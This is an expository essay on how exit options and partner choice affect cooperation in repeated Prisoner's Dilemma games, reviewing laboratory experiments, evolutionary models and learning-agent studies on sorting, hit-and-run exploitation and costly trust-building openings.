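# Exit options and partner choice as sources of power in learned cooperation

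## What changes when an agent can leave or choose its partner

An exit option is the ability to end an interaction and take either a fixed payoff or a new partner. Partner choice is the ability to pick a particular partner, usually based on information about how that partner has behaved. Economists, biologists, sociologists and computer scientists have studied how both might lead self-interested parties to cooperate, since a party who can leave does not have to put up with a cheat. But a cheat can also leave before anyone retaliates, and a party with good alternatives can demand more from a partner who has none. The agents in these studies may be people in a laboratory, strategies in an evolutionary model, or computer programs that learn by trial and error.

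Writers on the subject often conflate two questions. The first is whether cooperation becomes more common in a population when agents can move. The second is how, within a single pair, an agent that can leave treats a partner that cannot. Answering one does not settle the other, because a population could become far more cooperative on average while the few agents without alternatives did badly.

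### One partner or many

In a social dilemma, each party gains by not cooperating, but all do better if everyone cooperates than if no one does. The best-known case is the two-player Prisoner's Dilemma, which Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher first tried out on colleagues at the Rand Corporation in 1950. Each player either cooperates or defects without knowing the other's move. The table shows a player's payoffs and the letters usually used for them.

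| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Player cooperates** | R = 3 | S = 0 |
| **Player defects** | T = 5 | P = 1 |

A player gets more by defecting whatever the partner does, 5 instead of 3 against a cooperator and 1 instead of 0 against a defector. But if both defect, each gets 1, when they could have had 3 each by cooperating. Most models also require 2R to exceed T + S, so that two players cannot beat steady cooperation by taking turns exploiting each other. With these numbers, taking turns averages 2.5 per player per round.

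Playing repeatedly with the same partner changes which strategy earns the most. If the partner plays Tit-for-Tat, it cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move. If each round also has a 90% chance of being followed by another, the pair can expect to play ten rounds. Steady cooperation then earns 30 on average. Steady defection earns 5 in the first round and 1 in each later round, about 14 in all, and alternating between defection and cooperation earns about 26. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner’s Dilemma* (1997) uses the phrase "shadow of the future" for the chance of another round. With these payoffs, that chance must exceed two in three before steady cooperation is the best reply to Tit-for-Tat. The end must also be uncertain. Players who know which round is the last have no reason to cooperate in it, so they have no reason to cooperate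 in the round before, and so on back to the first.

Repetition supports cooperation here only because it gives a player's partner time to respond to the player's last move. Russell, Leung and Turrini (2026), in *The Dynamics of Policy Gradient in Social Dilemmas with Partner Selection*, studied very simple learners, each of which adjusts a single probability of cooperating and cannot vary it with the partner's last move. They proved that such a population drifts to universal defection even if pairs always stay together. Random matching prevents this response for every kind of player, because a defector's next partner is a stranger unaffected by the last round. Each round is then a one-off game in which defecting always earns one or two points more.

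An option to leave puts a pair somewhere between these cases. Graser, Fujiwara-Greve and colleagues (2025) point out in *Repeated games with partner choice* that it weakens punishment inside a partnership, because a defector can leave before being punished. It also adds a punishment, because the defector's partner can leave too. Which effect is stronger depends partly on what kind of leaving the rules allow.

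### Four kinds of mobility

The most limited kind of exit is one with a fixed payoff. In the "optional" Prisoner's Dilemma, each player has a third move, staying out. If either player chooses it, both receive a set amount between P and R, even if the other wanted to play. Players don't request particular partners, so nobody can be refused. The philosopher Philip Kitcher's example is a baboon that grooms itself instead of trading grooming with a partner. Defection is no longer always the best move, because the best reply to a defector is to stay out. If the exit payoff is 2, a player who plans to cooperate should play only if the chance of meeting a cooperator is above two in three, while a player who plans to defect needs a chance above only one in four. In Khodarinova and Webb's *Putting the Prisoner's Dilemma in Context*, once either player dissolves the partnership, each gets the same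 fixed sum in every later period.

In the opting-out game, a player who leaves a partner is paired again. Leung and Turrini (2024) describe the game in *Learning Partner Selection Rules that Sustain Cooperation in Social Dilemmas*. The program first pairs the players at random. Before each new round, every player decides whether to stay. If either member of a pair wants to leave, both enter a pool, and the program pairs the players in the pool at random for the next round. Either player can therefore end the partnership alone, but neither can choose the next partner or reject one before playing at least one round together. When the pool is small, a leaver may even get the same partner back. *Time and the Prisoner's Dilemma* describes a cross between this game and the one with a fixed exit payoff. A pair splits as soon as one player opts out, and both receive a set payoff. Unpaired players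 are matched again only at intervals, so leaving can mean a wait.

A third possibility is to choose partners by their past behavior. In *Partner Selection for the Emergence of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Systems* (Anastassacos, Hailes and Musolesi, 2019), every agent sees the last move of every other agent and selects one to play with. The selected agent cannot refuse, and any number of others may select it in the same round. An agent with a good record therefore plays more games, some of them with agents that mean to exploit it. *Preferential Partner Selection in an Evolutionary Study of Prisoner's Dilemma* (Ashlock, Smucker and colleagues) lets the chosen player refuse. Each player keeps a running estimate of the payoff it can expect from every other player, based on their past games together rather than a public record. It makes an offer to the player with the highest estimate and refuses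 offers from players whose estimates fall below a minimum. A player whose offer is refused gets a refusal payoff, and one who neither makes nor accepts an offer gets a "wallflower" payoff, so players can lose out by being too selective or by being unwanted.

The last kind is cutting and adding ties in a network, where an agent has several partners at once and can drop one while keeping the rest. An agent can normally cut a tie without the other's consent. The rules for adding one vary. Some models let an agent attach itself to any other, while others require both sides to agree, so an agent with a bad reputation may be unable to find a new partner. Losing one of several ties also hurts an agent less than losing its only partner. Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2016), in *Opting out against defection leads to stable coexistence with cooperation*, treat the opting-out game as the simplest possible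 changing network, in which every agent has exactly one tie.

These differences affect how far a finding generalizes. Results from agents that nobody can refuse provide little evidence about agents that need a partner's consent. The same is true when findings on random partner replacement are applied to agents that can check a potential partner's record first.

### Why the ability to leave is a form of power

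Suppose two agents cooperate and each earns 3 points a round. If they separated, one could earn 2.5 elsewhere and the other only 1. These amounts are their outside options. The first agent would lose half a point a round and the second would lose two, so the second has much more reason to put up with a bad bargain, an occasional defection or a larger share of the work. Dependence, in this sense, is how much an agent would lose if its partner left, and this loss measures the partner's power over it. In *Power-Dependence Relations*, the sociologist Emerson (1962) wrote that "power resides implicitly in the other's dependency".

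The value of an outside option also depends on what the agent would lose by moving. If an agent could earn 2.5 with someone new but would lose several rounds searching, its outside option is worth less than 2.5. Emerson also insisted that power belongs to a relation and not to a person. For example, an agent that can leave has power over a partner with nowhere to go, but almost none over a partner who would do just as well with someone else.

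In most of the models above, every agent has the same right to leave and faces the same pool of strangers. A better pool therefore makes both partners equally less dependent on each other, and neither gains an advantage. These models can show whether mobility raises cooperation in a population, but they have no weaker partners, so they can't show how an agent would treat one. A model that could show this would need one side to be unable to leave, have a worse outside option, or have less to offer.

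### Three outcomes to measure separately

Sorting means that cooperators come to play mostly with other cooperators because of who stays, who leaves or who gets chosen. One can measure it by comparing how often cooperators meet each other with how often they would under random matching. Sorting can increase while the overall number of cooperators stays the same, because it concerns who is paired with whom.

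Exploitation means defecting against a partner who cooperates. Anastassacos and colleagues count it round by round, alongside mutual cooperation and mutual defection. Partner choice could increase both sorting and exploitation. Ashlock and colleagues write that choice lets "nice players" interact with each other but also helps "predatory individuals" to find victims.

Abandonment means leaving a partner who has cooperated because another would give a higher payoff. It is the hardest of the three to observe. A simple count of departures combines people who leave a defector with people who leave a cooperator. Zhang and colleagues split their leaving rates by both players' last moves, which separates a cooperator who leaves a cooperator from a defector who takes the payoff of 5 and leaves. Only the second is hit-and-run, which means exploiting a partner and leaving before it can retaliate. Even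 these separate rates do not show why a player left.

The plain Prisoner's Dilemma also can't show whether agents would leave a loyal partner because it is weak, slow or poor. Every cooperating partner gives a cooperator a payoff of exactly 3, so a cooperator gains nothing by switching from one to another. The only way to get more than 3 is to find someone new and defect. Studying whether agents leave weaker partners requires a game in which partners differ in what they bring.

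### How learning agents decide

Many of the computer experiments use Q-learning, a reinforcement-learning method that keeps a running estimate of the long-run reward of each action in each state. The state is whatever the agent can observe, for instance "my partner cooperated last time". After each action the agent revises one estimate:

new Q(s, a) = (1 − α) × old Q(s, a) + α × (r + γ × best Q in the next state)

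Here *s* is the state, *a* the action, *r* the reward just received, α the learning rate and γ the weight on future rewards. Suppose the estimate for defecting against a cooperator is 20, the agent defects and receives 5, and its highest estimate in the next state is 18. With α at 0.05 and γ at 1, the new estimate is 0.95 × 20 + 0.05 × (5 + 18), or 20.15. The agent learns through thousands of these small updates. It mostly takes the action with the highest estimate but sometimes tries another, since otherwise it would never discover that a different action brings a higher return.

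This procedure does not refer to fairness or to the partner's welfare. Leung and Turrini set the immediate reward for the decision to stay or leave at zero, so leaving gains value only through the rounds that follow. The results of those rounds depend on other agents that are also still learning, so an estimate that was accurate a thousand episodes ago may be wrong now.

An agent that sees only its partner's last move has four possible rules for staying or leaving.

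| Rule | After the partner cooperates | After the partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Out-for-Tat | stay | leave |
| Reverse Out-for-Tat | leave | stay |
| Always stay | stay | stay |
| Always switch | leave | leave |

There are four corresponding rules for playing the game: always cooperate, always defect, Tit-for-Tat, and reverse Tit-for-Tat, which plays the opposite of the partner's last move. Any rule for staying can be paired with any rule for playing, which makes sixteen combinations. Unlike Tit-for-Tat, Out-for-Tat leaves a defector instead of retaliating.

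Since either member can break a pair, two agents that both follow Out-for-Tat stay together only if both cooperated, and two that follow the reverse rule stay together only if both defected. Russell and colleagues define the rules by pairs in this way, and their analysis implies, surprisingly, that over two rounds the reverse rule rewards cooperation exactly as much as Out-for-Tat does. Out-for-Tat lets cooperators stay with each other, while the reverse rule keeps defectors together and gives every cooperator a new partner. Under both rules, a cooperator can expect a more cooperative partner in the next round than a defector can, provided that agents in the population differ in how often they cooperate. If they are all alike, changing partners makes no difference.

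### When hit-and-run pays

Consider an agent that always defects and always switches. Let *p* be the share of strangers who cooperate when they first meet it. It earns 5 from each of those and 1 from each of the others, so its average is

5*p* + 1(1 − *p*) = 1 + 4*p* per round.

A member of a steady cooperating pair earns 3. Hit-and-run earns more only when 1 + 4*p* exceeds 3, that is, when *p* is above one half. Among strangers who all cooperate, it earns 5 every round, the highest payoff in the game. Graser and colleagues explain that a population in which everyone opens with cooperation cannot be stable once leaving is free, because a single newcomer that defects and leaves would earn more than anyone else in it.

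In general, the threshold is (R − P) / (T − P). Anastassacos and colleagues set T at 4 instead of 5, which raises the threshold to two thirds, so their agents had less to gain from hit-and-run than they would have had with the usual payoffs. Delay matters even more. If agents had to sit out one round and earn zero each time they changed partners, hit-and-run would average at most 2.5 per round and would never earn more than staying in a cooperating pair.

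A cooperator earns 3 a round only after it has found a good partner. Until then, it has to cooperate with strangers. When *p* is one third, a cooperator that leaves every defector will meet two of them on average, and earn nothing from either, before it finds a partner to stay with. Hit-and-run earns about 2.3 a round at that *p*, so its total stays ahead of the cooperator's for roughly nine rounds. An exploiter can therefore do better in a short game even if it would fall behind in a longer one.

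Finally, *p* describes the strangers an agent meets, and cooperators become scarcer among them than in the population as a whole. Suppose half of a large population cooperates, half defects, and everyone follows Out-for-Tat. After the first round, a quarter of all agents are in cooperating pairs and stay together. The rest return to the pool, where only one in three is now a cooperator. That share falls to one in four after the second round and one in five after the third. Hit-and-run therefore earns 3 in the first round, about 2.3 in the second and 2 in the third, although the population still contains as many cooperators as before. Accidental breakups of cooperating pairs slow this decline by returning cooperators to the pool. In the experiment of Zhang and colleagues, the computer dissolved pairs with a probability of one in six after every round, so defectors could still meet some cooperators.

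## The view that mobile agents sort toward cooperators

The most hopeful view is that exit and partner choice help cooperators more than they help defectors. A pair of cooperators earns more in total than any other pair, so both have good reason to stay. A defector does well only while it has someone to exploit. If cooperators can refuse or leave defectors, the defectors should end up with each other or with nobody, even if no one sets out to punish them. Some supporters think this sorting happens when people decide whether to play at all, while others think it happens later, when they decide whether to stay.

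### The prediction that cooperators would leave

Research on the question began with the opposite expectation. Orbell, Schwartz-Shea and Simmons (1984), in *Do Cooperators Exit More Readily than Defectors?*, predicted that an exit option would cause a group to lose its cooperators, assuming that everyone wanted only to earn as much as possible. An example in Orbell, Dawes and Schwartz-Shea (1994), *Trust, Social Categories, and Individuals*, helps explain why. Two cooperators get 2 each, and two defectors lose 1 each. If one cooperates and the other defects, the defector gets 6 and the cooperator loses 4. Anyone who stays out gets nothing. If two people both think a stranger has a 60% chance of cooperating, the one who plans to cooperate expects to lose 0.4 by playing, while the one who plans to defect expects to gain 3.2. A cooperator should play only if the chance is above two in three,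 but a defector needs only one in seven, so a cooperator may leave a group that a defector with the same opinion of it would stay in.

*Do Cooperators Exit More Readily than Defectors?* (1984) tested this with a group version of the Prisoner's Dilemma. Participants first chose between cooperating and defecting, then said whether they wanted to stay in the game. Contrary to the prediction, cooperators did not leave more often than defectors, and there was some evidence that defectors left more. Cooperators were more optimistic about how many others would cooperate, but the paper rejects this as the explanation. It concludes that cooperators often stayed when leaving would have paid better, out of the same concern for the group that had led them to cooperate.

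Orbell and Dawes (1993), in *Social-Welfare, Cooperators Advantage, and the Option of Not Playing the Game*, argued that people judge what others will do partly from what they themselves intend to do, a tendency psychologists call false consensus. People who intend to cooperate therefore expect cooperation and are willing to play, while those who intend to defect expect defection and stay out. Because cooperators enter more games, they meet each other more often than they would if everyone had to play, even if they have no information about their partners.

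The difference in beliefs has to be large enough to outweigh the defector's better payoffs. In the example above, cooperators would have to put the chance of cooperation above two in three, and defectors below one in seven. The requirement is easier to meet when there is less to gain from defecting and less to lose from being exploited. If the payoffs were 3 and −2 instead of 6 and −4, the thresholds would be one in two and one in four.

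In a laboratory experiment, Orbell and Dawes found that people earned more in total when they could decline to play. People who intended to cooperate also did better relative to those who intended to defect. Orbell and Dawes attributed both results to the cooperators' greater willingness to play, and found no sign that cooperators could recognize defectors and avoid them.

The 1994 paper, which was mainly about gender, describes a similar experiment in more detail. Six people sat facing each other, each with $20 earned by answering a questionnaire. Each person played one game with each of the other five, choosing whether to cooperate. Someone who exploited all five would win another $20, and someone whom all five exploited would lose everything. One group of 108 people had to play every game, while another 108 could opt out of any game, in which case both players got nothing from it. Those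 who had to play cooperated in about 45% of their decisions, compared with about 54% for those who could opt out, counting only the decisions in which they chose to play.

People chose to play only about two thirds of the time, so cooperative choices made up roughly 36% of all decisions, a smaller share than when everyone had to play. This qualifies the apparent support for the entry argument, because an exit option can make the games people do play more cooperative while reducing cooperation overall.

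People might also sort by choosing partners who look trustworthy. Myagkov and Orbell tested this in *Mindreading and Manipulation in an Ecology of Prisoner's Dilemma Games*, using students who could see each other but knew nothing about each other's past choices. The students first played five games with unidentified partners, to measure how often each cooperated, and then picked partners by sight. In the first set of experiments, with 132 students, 7% of those who had never cooperated went unchosen, compared with 23% of those who had cooperated more than twice. In a second set, with 102 students, the figures were 8% and 21%. The most cooperative groups contained only 13 and 14 students, so the size of the difference is uncertain, but cooperators had no advantage. If strangers sort toward cooperators without knowing their records, it is probably not because they can recognize them by sight.

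### What people do when they cannot get out

In these experiments, nobody sees what people who leave a game would have done if they had stayed. The 1984 experiment avoided this problem by asking people for their choice before they left. But as Hauk and Nagel (2000) point out in *Choice of Partners in Multiple Two-Person Prisoner's Dilemma Games*, people who were about to leave had no financial reason to answer truthfully, since their choice would not count. Orbell and Dawes estimated the intentions of those who stayed out from the behavior of other people who had to play. But a person might well cooperate in a game they have to play and defect in one they can leave, or the reverse.

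Hauk and Nagel's solution was to let players choose exit but sometimes make them play anyway. Two cooperators received 5 each, and two defectors lost 1 each. When a defector met a cooperator, the defector received 7 and the cooperator lost 6. If a pair did not play, both got zero, which was better than defecting together. In one version, everyone had to play. In another, a pair played only if both wanted to. In the new version, a pair played if either player wanted to, even if the other chose exit.

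Each version had 21 students in three sessions of seven. Each student played separate games with the other six members of the session for ten rounds. The computer then gave everyone new identities and the ten rounds began again, ten times in all.

Players who had chosen to exit but had to play anyway defected 81% of the time, compared with 24% for players who had chosen to enter. This is the most direct evidence that most people who want to leave a game would defect in it.

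The players who defected after failing to leave were not necessarily defectors by nature. The figures cover all ten rounds, during which most players learned something about their partners. Players chose exit 68% of the time after both had defected, 48% after cooperating with a partner who defected, and 2% after both had cooperated. A player who tries to leave a defector, fails, and then defects may be responding to that partner. Players who had just exploited a cooperator also chose exit 49% of the time. Leaving brought no new partner, so they could not have been looking for a new victim, but they may have wanted to avoid retaliation.

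The label "cooperator" often describes a decision better than a person, because many people cooperate with some partners and defect against others at once. In the first round, before any partner had acted, 43% of the students in the compulsory version did this. *Multiple prisoner's dilemma games with(out) an outside option* (Hauk, 1999) had already reported that most people treated partners with identical histories differently, and that this continued as they gained experience.

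The totals from the three versions also help to separate sorting from an increase in cooperation.

| | Everyone must play | Play if either wants to | Play only if both want to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperated, share of all choices | 36% | 38% | 25% |
| Defected, share of all choices | 64% | 26% | 20% |
| No game | none | 36% | 54% |
| Cooperated, share of games played | 36% | 58% | 51% |

In both voluntary versions, people cooperated more in the games they played, mainly because many games that would have involved defection did not take place. Cooperation as a share of all choices hardly changed when one player's wish to play was enough, and it was lower when both had to agree. With three sessions per version, the lower figure could be due to chance, but Hauk and Nagel offer a plausible reason for it. If a discouraged partner can refuse to play, a player cannot win that partner back by cooperating.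 An unrestricted right to leave protects people from defectors but can also end a relationship that might have recovered.

Cooperation also depends on how the exit payoff compares with the payoff from mutual defection. In another version of Hauk's 1999 experiment, mutual defection paid 1 instead of losing 1, so leaving for zero was worse than mutual defection. Cooperation was much lower than in the compulsory game where mutual defection lost money. Hauk attributes this to people risking cooperation to escape a loss but settling for defection when it gave them a small, safe gain. The evidence that exit makes the remaining games more cooperative comes mainly from games where leaving is better than mutual defection.

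### Paying for better company

In *Compensating the cooperators*, Bohnet and Kübler (2005) observed both the people who joined a better group and those who did not. They offered two versions of the Prisoner's Dilemma. In both, two cooperators earned 350 cents each, two defectors earned 150 each, and a defector paired with a cooperator earned 500. The exploited cooperator got nothing in the standard game and 100 cents in the "insured" game. The insurance should appeal most to people who plan to cooperate, since defectors never receive it.

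Everyone started with a right to the standard game and could bid for a place in the insured one. If there were ten places, the ten highest bidders got them and each paid the eleventh-highest bid. The losers played the standard game, so the researchers could see whether the losers cooperated. Everyone played five rounds, each with a new partner chosen at random from the same version of the game. The researchers held an auction before every round in some sessions and only before the first round in others. They assigned a separate group of 48 people to the two games without bidding.

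Insurance alone did not increase cooperation. When the researchers assigned people to a game, 29% cooperated in the first round of the insured version and 42% in the standard version, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

| First-round cooperation | Insured game | Standard game |
|---|---|---|
| Assigned by the researchers | 29% | 42% |
| Auction every round, places for about two thirds | 48% | 4% |
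| Auction every round, places for about one third | 54% | 27% |
| One auction, places for about one third | 55% | 26% |

People who intended to cooperate were more likely to buy their way into the insured game, and first-round cooperation across both games was about the same with auctions as without them. This is good evidence that the auctions sorted cooperators into the insured game rather than making more people cooperate.

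The sorting was also incomplete. Bohnet and Kübler expected about a third of people to cooperate, and the insured game had places for only a third, so it could have been filled entirely with cooperators. Instead, almost half of its players defected in the first round. Only 24% of the first-round cooperators who met a defector cooperated again, compared with 75% of those who met another cooperator. By the fifth round, no auction session had an overall cooperation rate above 15%. Cooperation fell just as fast with a single auction, when no new defectors could enter the insured game, so the defectors already inside were probably enough to cause the decline.

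The payoffs help explain why the price of a place in the insured game did not keep defectors out. In one session, half the players in the insured game cooperated in the first round, compared with a tenth in the standard game. A defector could therefore expect 325 cents in the insured game and 185 in the standard one, a difference of 140. A cooperator could expect 225 and 35, a difference of 190. Only cooperators would have gained by paying between 140 and 190 cents for a place. The actual price was 85, so defectors gained too.

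Better sorting would have made the problem worse. If everyone in the insured game cooperated and everyone in the standard game defected, a cooperator would earn 350 cents in the insured game instead of nothing, and a defector would earn 500 instead of 150. A place in the insured game would be worth 350 cents to both, so no price would attract cooperators and deter defectors. Players also could not leave or remove a particular defector once they were in the group, as they can in experiments where people repeatedly change partners.

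### Refusing a game and leaving one

Orbell and Dawes's argument concerns people who decide whether to play before they know what their partner will do. *Entry or Exit?* (Nosenzo and Tufano, 2015) compared this option with being able to leave after seeing the partner's choice, in a game that each pair played only once. Each player had 20 tokens and earned 3 points for each token they kept. Each token put in a shared account earned both players 2 points. Two players who kept everything earned 60 points each, and two who shared everything earned 80 each.

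In an experiment by Nosenzo and Tufano, people who had to play contributed 22% of their tokens on average. In other pairs, either player could opt out of the game, and both then received 61 points. Those who did play also contributed 22%. Only 14% of people opted out, so Nosenzo and Tufano raised the amount for opting out to 70 points. Half the participants then opted out, but contributions in the remaining games were still about 22%.

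The researchers had also used an earlier game to measure the beliefs on which the entry argument depends. They recorded whether each person would return a partner's cooperation and how many others that person expected to do the same. Cooperators were more optimistic, as Orbell and Dawes had said. But neither being a cooperator nor being optimistic seemed to affect whether people entered the later game. This is a serious problem for the idea that false consensus sorts people. However, the two experiments differed in several ways, and Nosenzo and Tufano do not claim to know which difference mattered.

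The option to leave afterward had a much larger effect. Players first chose their contributions, then saw what their partner had given and could cancel the game, leaving both with 61 points. Average contributions rose to 47%, and the share of people who gave nothing fell from 43% to 25%. Nosenzo and Tufano conclude that people contributed more because they expected a partner to leave a free-rider. Part of the increase may have occurred because the option also made contributing safe, since anyone who gave generously and got nothing back could cancel and still receive 61 points.

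### Leaving as a punishment

The evolutionary version of the argument also depends on what happens after partners have seen each other's behavior. The option to leave weakens punishment within a pair, but it also lets agents punish a partner by leaving. Graser and colleagues simulated the evolution of strategies with and without this option to find the net effect, and substantially more cooperation evolved when agents could leave.

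One reason was sorting, in that individuals who stayed together tended to be about equally dependable. Biologists often explain why cooperators meet each other by kinship, since relatives are likely to share a tendency to cooperate. Graser and colleagues obtained a similar pattern among unrelated individuals, simply because they could choose whether to stay.

This can reverse the advantage of defecting. Suppose again that half of a large population always cooperates, the other half always defects, and everyone follows Out-for-Tat, so cooperators become scarcer among strangers each round. The payoffs are the usual 5, 3, 1 and 0.

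| Round | Cooperators with a cooperating partner | Defectors with a cooperating partner | Cooperator's average payoff | Defector's average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1.50 | 3.00 |
| 2 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 2.00 | 2.33 |
| 3 | 3/4 | 1/4 | 2.25 | 2.00 |
| 4 | 4/5 | 1/5 | 2.40 | 1.80 |
| 5 | 5/6 | 1/6 | 2.50 | 1.67 |
| 6 | 6/7 | 1/7 | 2.57 | 1.57 |

Cooperators earn more per round from the third round onward, but their early losses leave them slightly behind after five rounds, with a total of 10.65 against 10.80. After six rounds they lead by 13.22 to 12.37. If individuals live for at least six rounds and have offspring in proportion to what they earn, cooperation will spread from this starting point.

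The result depends on starting with many cooperators. A lone cooperator among defectors would keep leaving and never find a better partner, earning 0 each round while the defectors earned 1. Sorting can make cooperation advantageous once there are enough cooperators, but this example does not explain where the first ones come from.

### Why cooperation needs variation

Russell and colleagues examined this starting problem mathematically for agents that learn rather than evolve. Each agent adjusts its single probability of cooperating by policy gradient, a method that makes an action more likely when higher rewards follow it. In each round, an agent receives *b* if its partner cooperates and an extra *c* if the agent itself defects, so the only possible reward for cooperating is a better partner later.

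Suppose a game lasts two rounds and a pair stays together only if both cooperated. Let *m* be the population's average probability of cooperating. An agent that defects in the first round always gets a new partner, who cooperates with probability *m*.

An agent that cooperates keeps its partner if the partner cooperated too. Suppose the partner's probability of cooperating is *y*. With probability *y*, the pair stays together and the partner again has probability *y* of cooperating in the second round. With probability 1 − *y*, the agent gets a stranger, who cooperates with probability *m*. The chance of having a cooperating partner in the second round is therefore

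*y*² + (1 − *y*)*m*.

Averaged over all the partners the agent might have met, this chance is the mean of *y*² plus *m* − *m*². Since the variance of *y*, which measures how much agents differ, is the mean of *y*² minus *m*², the average chance is *m* plus the variance. Cooperating in the first round raises the expected payoff in the second by *b* times the variance.

The cost is *c* in the first round and *c* again in the second, where cooperating brings no later benefit. The agent pays both because it uses the same probability of cooperating in each round. The total advantage of cooperating is

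*b* × variance − 2*c*,

and learning moves the agents toward cooperation, on average, when this is positive.

Suppose *b* = 10 and *c* = 1. If half the agents always cooperate and half always defect, the variance is 1/4. An agent that cooperates in the first round has a 75% chance of a cooperating partner in the second, compared with 50% if it defects. Cooperating therefore gains 2.5 points and loses 2, a net gain of half a point. If every agent instead cooperates with probability one half, the average is the same but the variance is zero. Keeping a partner who happened to cooperate is then no better than drawing a stranger, because both are equally likely to cooperate next time, so cooperating loses 2 points and gains nothing.

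The same reasoning applies whatever probability the agents share. Sorting therefore cannot start cooperation in a population where everyone behaves alike, because no partner is better than any other.

Even with variation, the condition is hard to meet over two rounds. The variance of a probability cannot exceed 1/4, so *b* must be more than eight times *c*. The paper's stated requirement, more than four times *c*, does not follow from its formula. If the agents' probabilities were spread evenly from 0 to 1, the variance would be 1/12 and *b* would have to be more than 24 times *c*. Longer games relax the condition because agents have more time to benefit from a good partnership.

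The same formula holds for ROFT, the paper's version of Reverse Out-for-Tat, under which a pair stays together only if both defected. Elsewhere, the name usually means a rule for a single agent, which leaves partners who cooperate and stays with those who defect, regardless of its own action. The two versions can lead to different outcomes when only one partner follows the rule, so the favorable result for ROFT does not show that a single agent would gain by leaving cooperators.

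If a population starts out uniform, the necessary variation can come from chance during learning. Two identical agents may meet different partners, receive different rewards and adjust in different directions. A high learning rate makes each adjustment larger, so their behavior diverges faster. Russell and colleagues started every simulated agent with a one-half probability of cooperating. Under the rule that keeps cooperators together, a cooperating group could form if the learning rate was high enough.

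Their main simulations used 1,000 agents with varied starting probabilities and set *b* to 3 and *c* to 0.1, which left agents very little to gain from defecting. Under both Out-for-Tat and ROFT, the population split into one group that cooperated and another that defected. The researchers imposed these rules, so the simulations do not show whether trained agents would learn whom to leave.

Russell and colleagues also proved that the population never reaches full cooperation in the version of the model without random noise, which is a reason to expect some defectors to remain. As more agents cooperate and become alike, the variance falls, and so does the reward for cooperating.

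## The view that mobility lets agents exploit and move on

Others think the option to leave helps defectors more than cooperators. Retaliation works only on a partner who stays, so an agent has much less reason to cooperate if it can defect, leave at once and find a partner who knows nothing about its past.

### How leaving defeats retaliation

In the grim trigger strategy, a player cooperates until its partner defects and then defects forever. Berker and Conitzer (2024), in *Computing Optimal Equilibria in Repeated Games with Restarts*, point out that the threat of permanent defection fails among anonymous players who can change partners, because a "serial defector" can exploit one partner after another even if every one of them would have retaliated. They think this matters especially for AI agents such as trading bots, which may be able to conceal their identities more easily than people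 can.

Fujiwara-Greve and Okuno-Fujiwara (2009), in *Voluntarily Separable Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, studied a large population playing the opting-out game with no information about strangers. Players die at random and new ones replace them, so even good partnerships eventually end. No equilibrium has everyone cooperating at the first meeting, because players would then do best by defecting and leaving for a new partner. But everyone defecting and leaving is an equilibrium, because a lone cooperator would do worse than the rest.

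Even so, Fujiwara-Greve and Okuno-Fujiwara found that a small group could successfully enter this population by defecting once, staying with anyone who also defected and was willing to stay, and then cooperating. Members of the group earn the same as everyone else while they look for each other, and more once they meet. This gives supporters of sorting one way to explain where the first cooperators come from.

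Kangas (2026), in *Strategic Exit and Unilateral Control*, generalizes the escape argument. In a long repeated game, some strategies fix a relation between the two players' payoffs whatever the opponent does. Tit-for-Tat, for example, gives both players the same long-run average. An opponent who gets 5 by defecting must later accept 0 before the two can cooperate again, but one who can leave after defecting keeps the 5 and avoids the 0.

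Kangas proved that with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, no strategy can enforce a relation involving only the two players' total payoffs if the opponent can leave after any round. The proof compares an opponent who leaves just before a certain round with one who plays that round and then leaves. If the relation holds in both cases, the payoffs from the extra round must balance on their own, so a strategy can't rely on later rounds to correct an earlier one. A player can still enforce a relation that also includes the length of the partnership. For example, if a player always cooperates, twice its own total plus three times its opponent's equals 15 times the expected number of rounds, however the opponent plays.

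The theorem also rules out strategies that force an opponent to accept a fixed, unfair share, so an option to leave protects players from some kinds of exploitation as well. It assumes that leaving gives a payoff of zero and does not model the search for a new partner.

### A costly start to each partnership

The standard remedy is to make a new partnership worth less than an established one. Suppose everyone defects in the first two rounds with a new partner, then cooperates, and leaves any partner who deviates. An agent that cheats in the third round and leaves gets 1, 1 and 5 from each partner, an average of 2.33, which is less than the 3 per round it would get by staying. One opening round of defection would not be enough. The cheat would get 1 and then 5, an average of exactly 3, and it would get the 5 immediately, while an agent that stayed could lose its later payoffs if its partner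 died.

Economists call this early period with a new partner trust-building, and Berker and Conitzer call it hazing. In an ordinary repeated game, players who cooperate never have to carry out their threats, so they lose nothing by making them. Fleischmann, Fragkia and Berker (2025) note in *Beyond Symmetry in Repeated Games with Restarts* that anonymous players have to take the loss in advance. Everyone takes it with every new partner, including agents who never cheated and whose last partner died.

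The table applies Fujiwara-Greve and Okuno-Fujiwara's condition to the usual payoffs. Cooperators get 3 points a round and defectors get 1, so the gain from cooperation is 2 points a round.

| Chance that a pair survives each round | Opening rounds of defection needed | Average payoff per round | Share of the gain lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 2 | 2.81 | 10% |
| 90% | 2 | 2.62 | 19% |
| 70% | 2 | 1.98 | 51% |
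| 60% | 3 | 1.43 | 78% |

At 50% or below, no opening is long enough. The remedy therefore wastes little of the gain when partnerships usually last long, but most of it when they are short.

A single pair could do better by skipping the opening and cooperating at once, since either partner would still lose by leaving and going through an opening with someone else. Fujiwara-Greve and Okuno-Fujiwara consider newcomers who recognize each other by a private signal and start cooperating sooner. If the newcomers' own arrangement must also be stable, they can displace openings that are longer than necessary, but not the shortest one that sustains cooperation.

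Partners can sometimes waste less by replacing some of their initial defection with limited cooperation. In Berker and Conitzer's main example, each partner gets 4 points from mutual defection, 5 from limited cooperation and 8 from full cooperation. A cheat gets 11 from a partner whose cooperation is limited and 14 from one who cooperates fully. If partners defect for one round, cooperate in the limited way for one round and then cooperate fully, each gives up 4 points and then 3, which is more than the 6 a player could later gain by cheating. Two rounds of defection would also work, but each partner would give up 8 points. Starting with limited cooperation would fail, because a cheat could get 11 from a new partner every round.

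The opening that loses the fewest points may also be unfair. Fleischmann and colleagues describe a game in which two cooperators get 99 points each and a cheat gets 100. An opening round that gave both players nothing would lose them 198 points in total compared with cooperating. One that gave the first player 50 and the second 5 would lose them only 143, but 94 of those would be the second player's. In the main version of the model, players keep the same role with every new partner, so the same player would take the larger loss each time.

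One reply from supporters of sorting is that not everyone needs to start by defecting. Fujiwara-Greve and Okuno-Fujiwara found stable populations in which some players cooperate sooner than others. The risk of being exploited by a stranger gives players a reason to keep a good partner, so the presence of some exploiters helps deter cheating.

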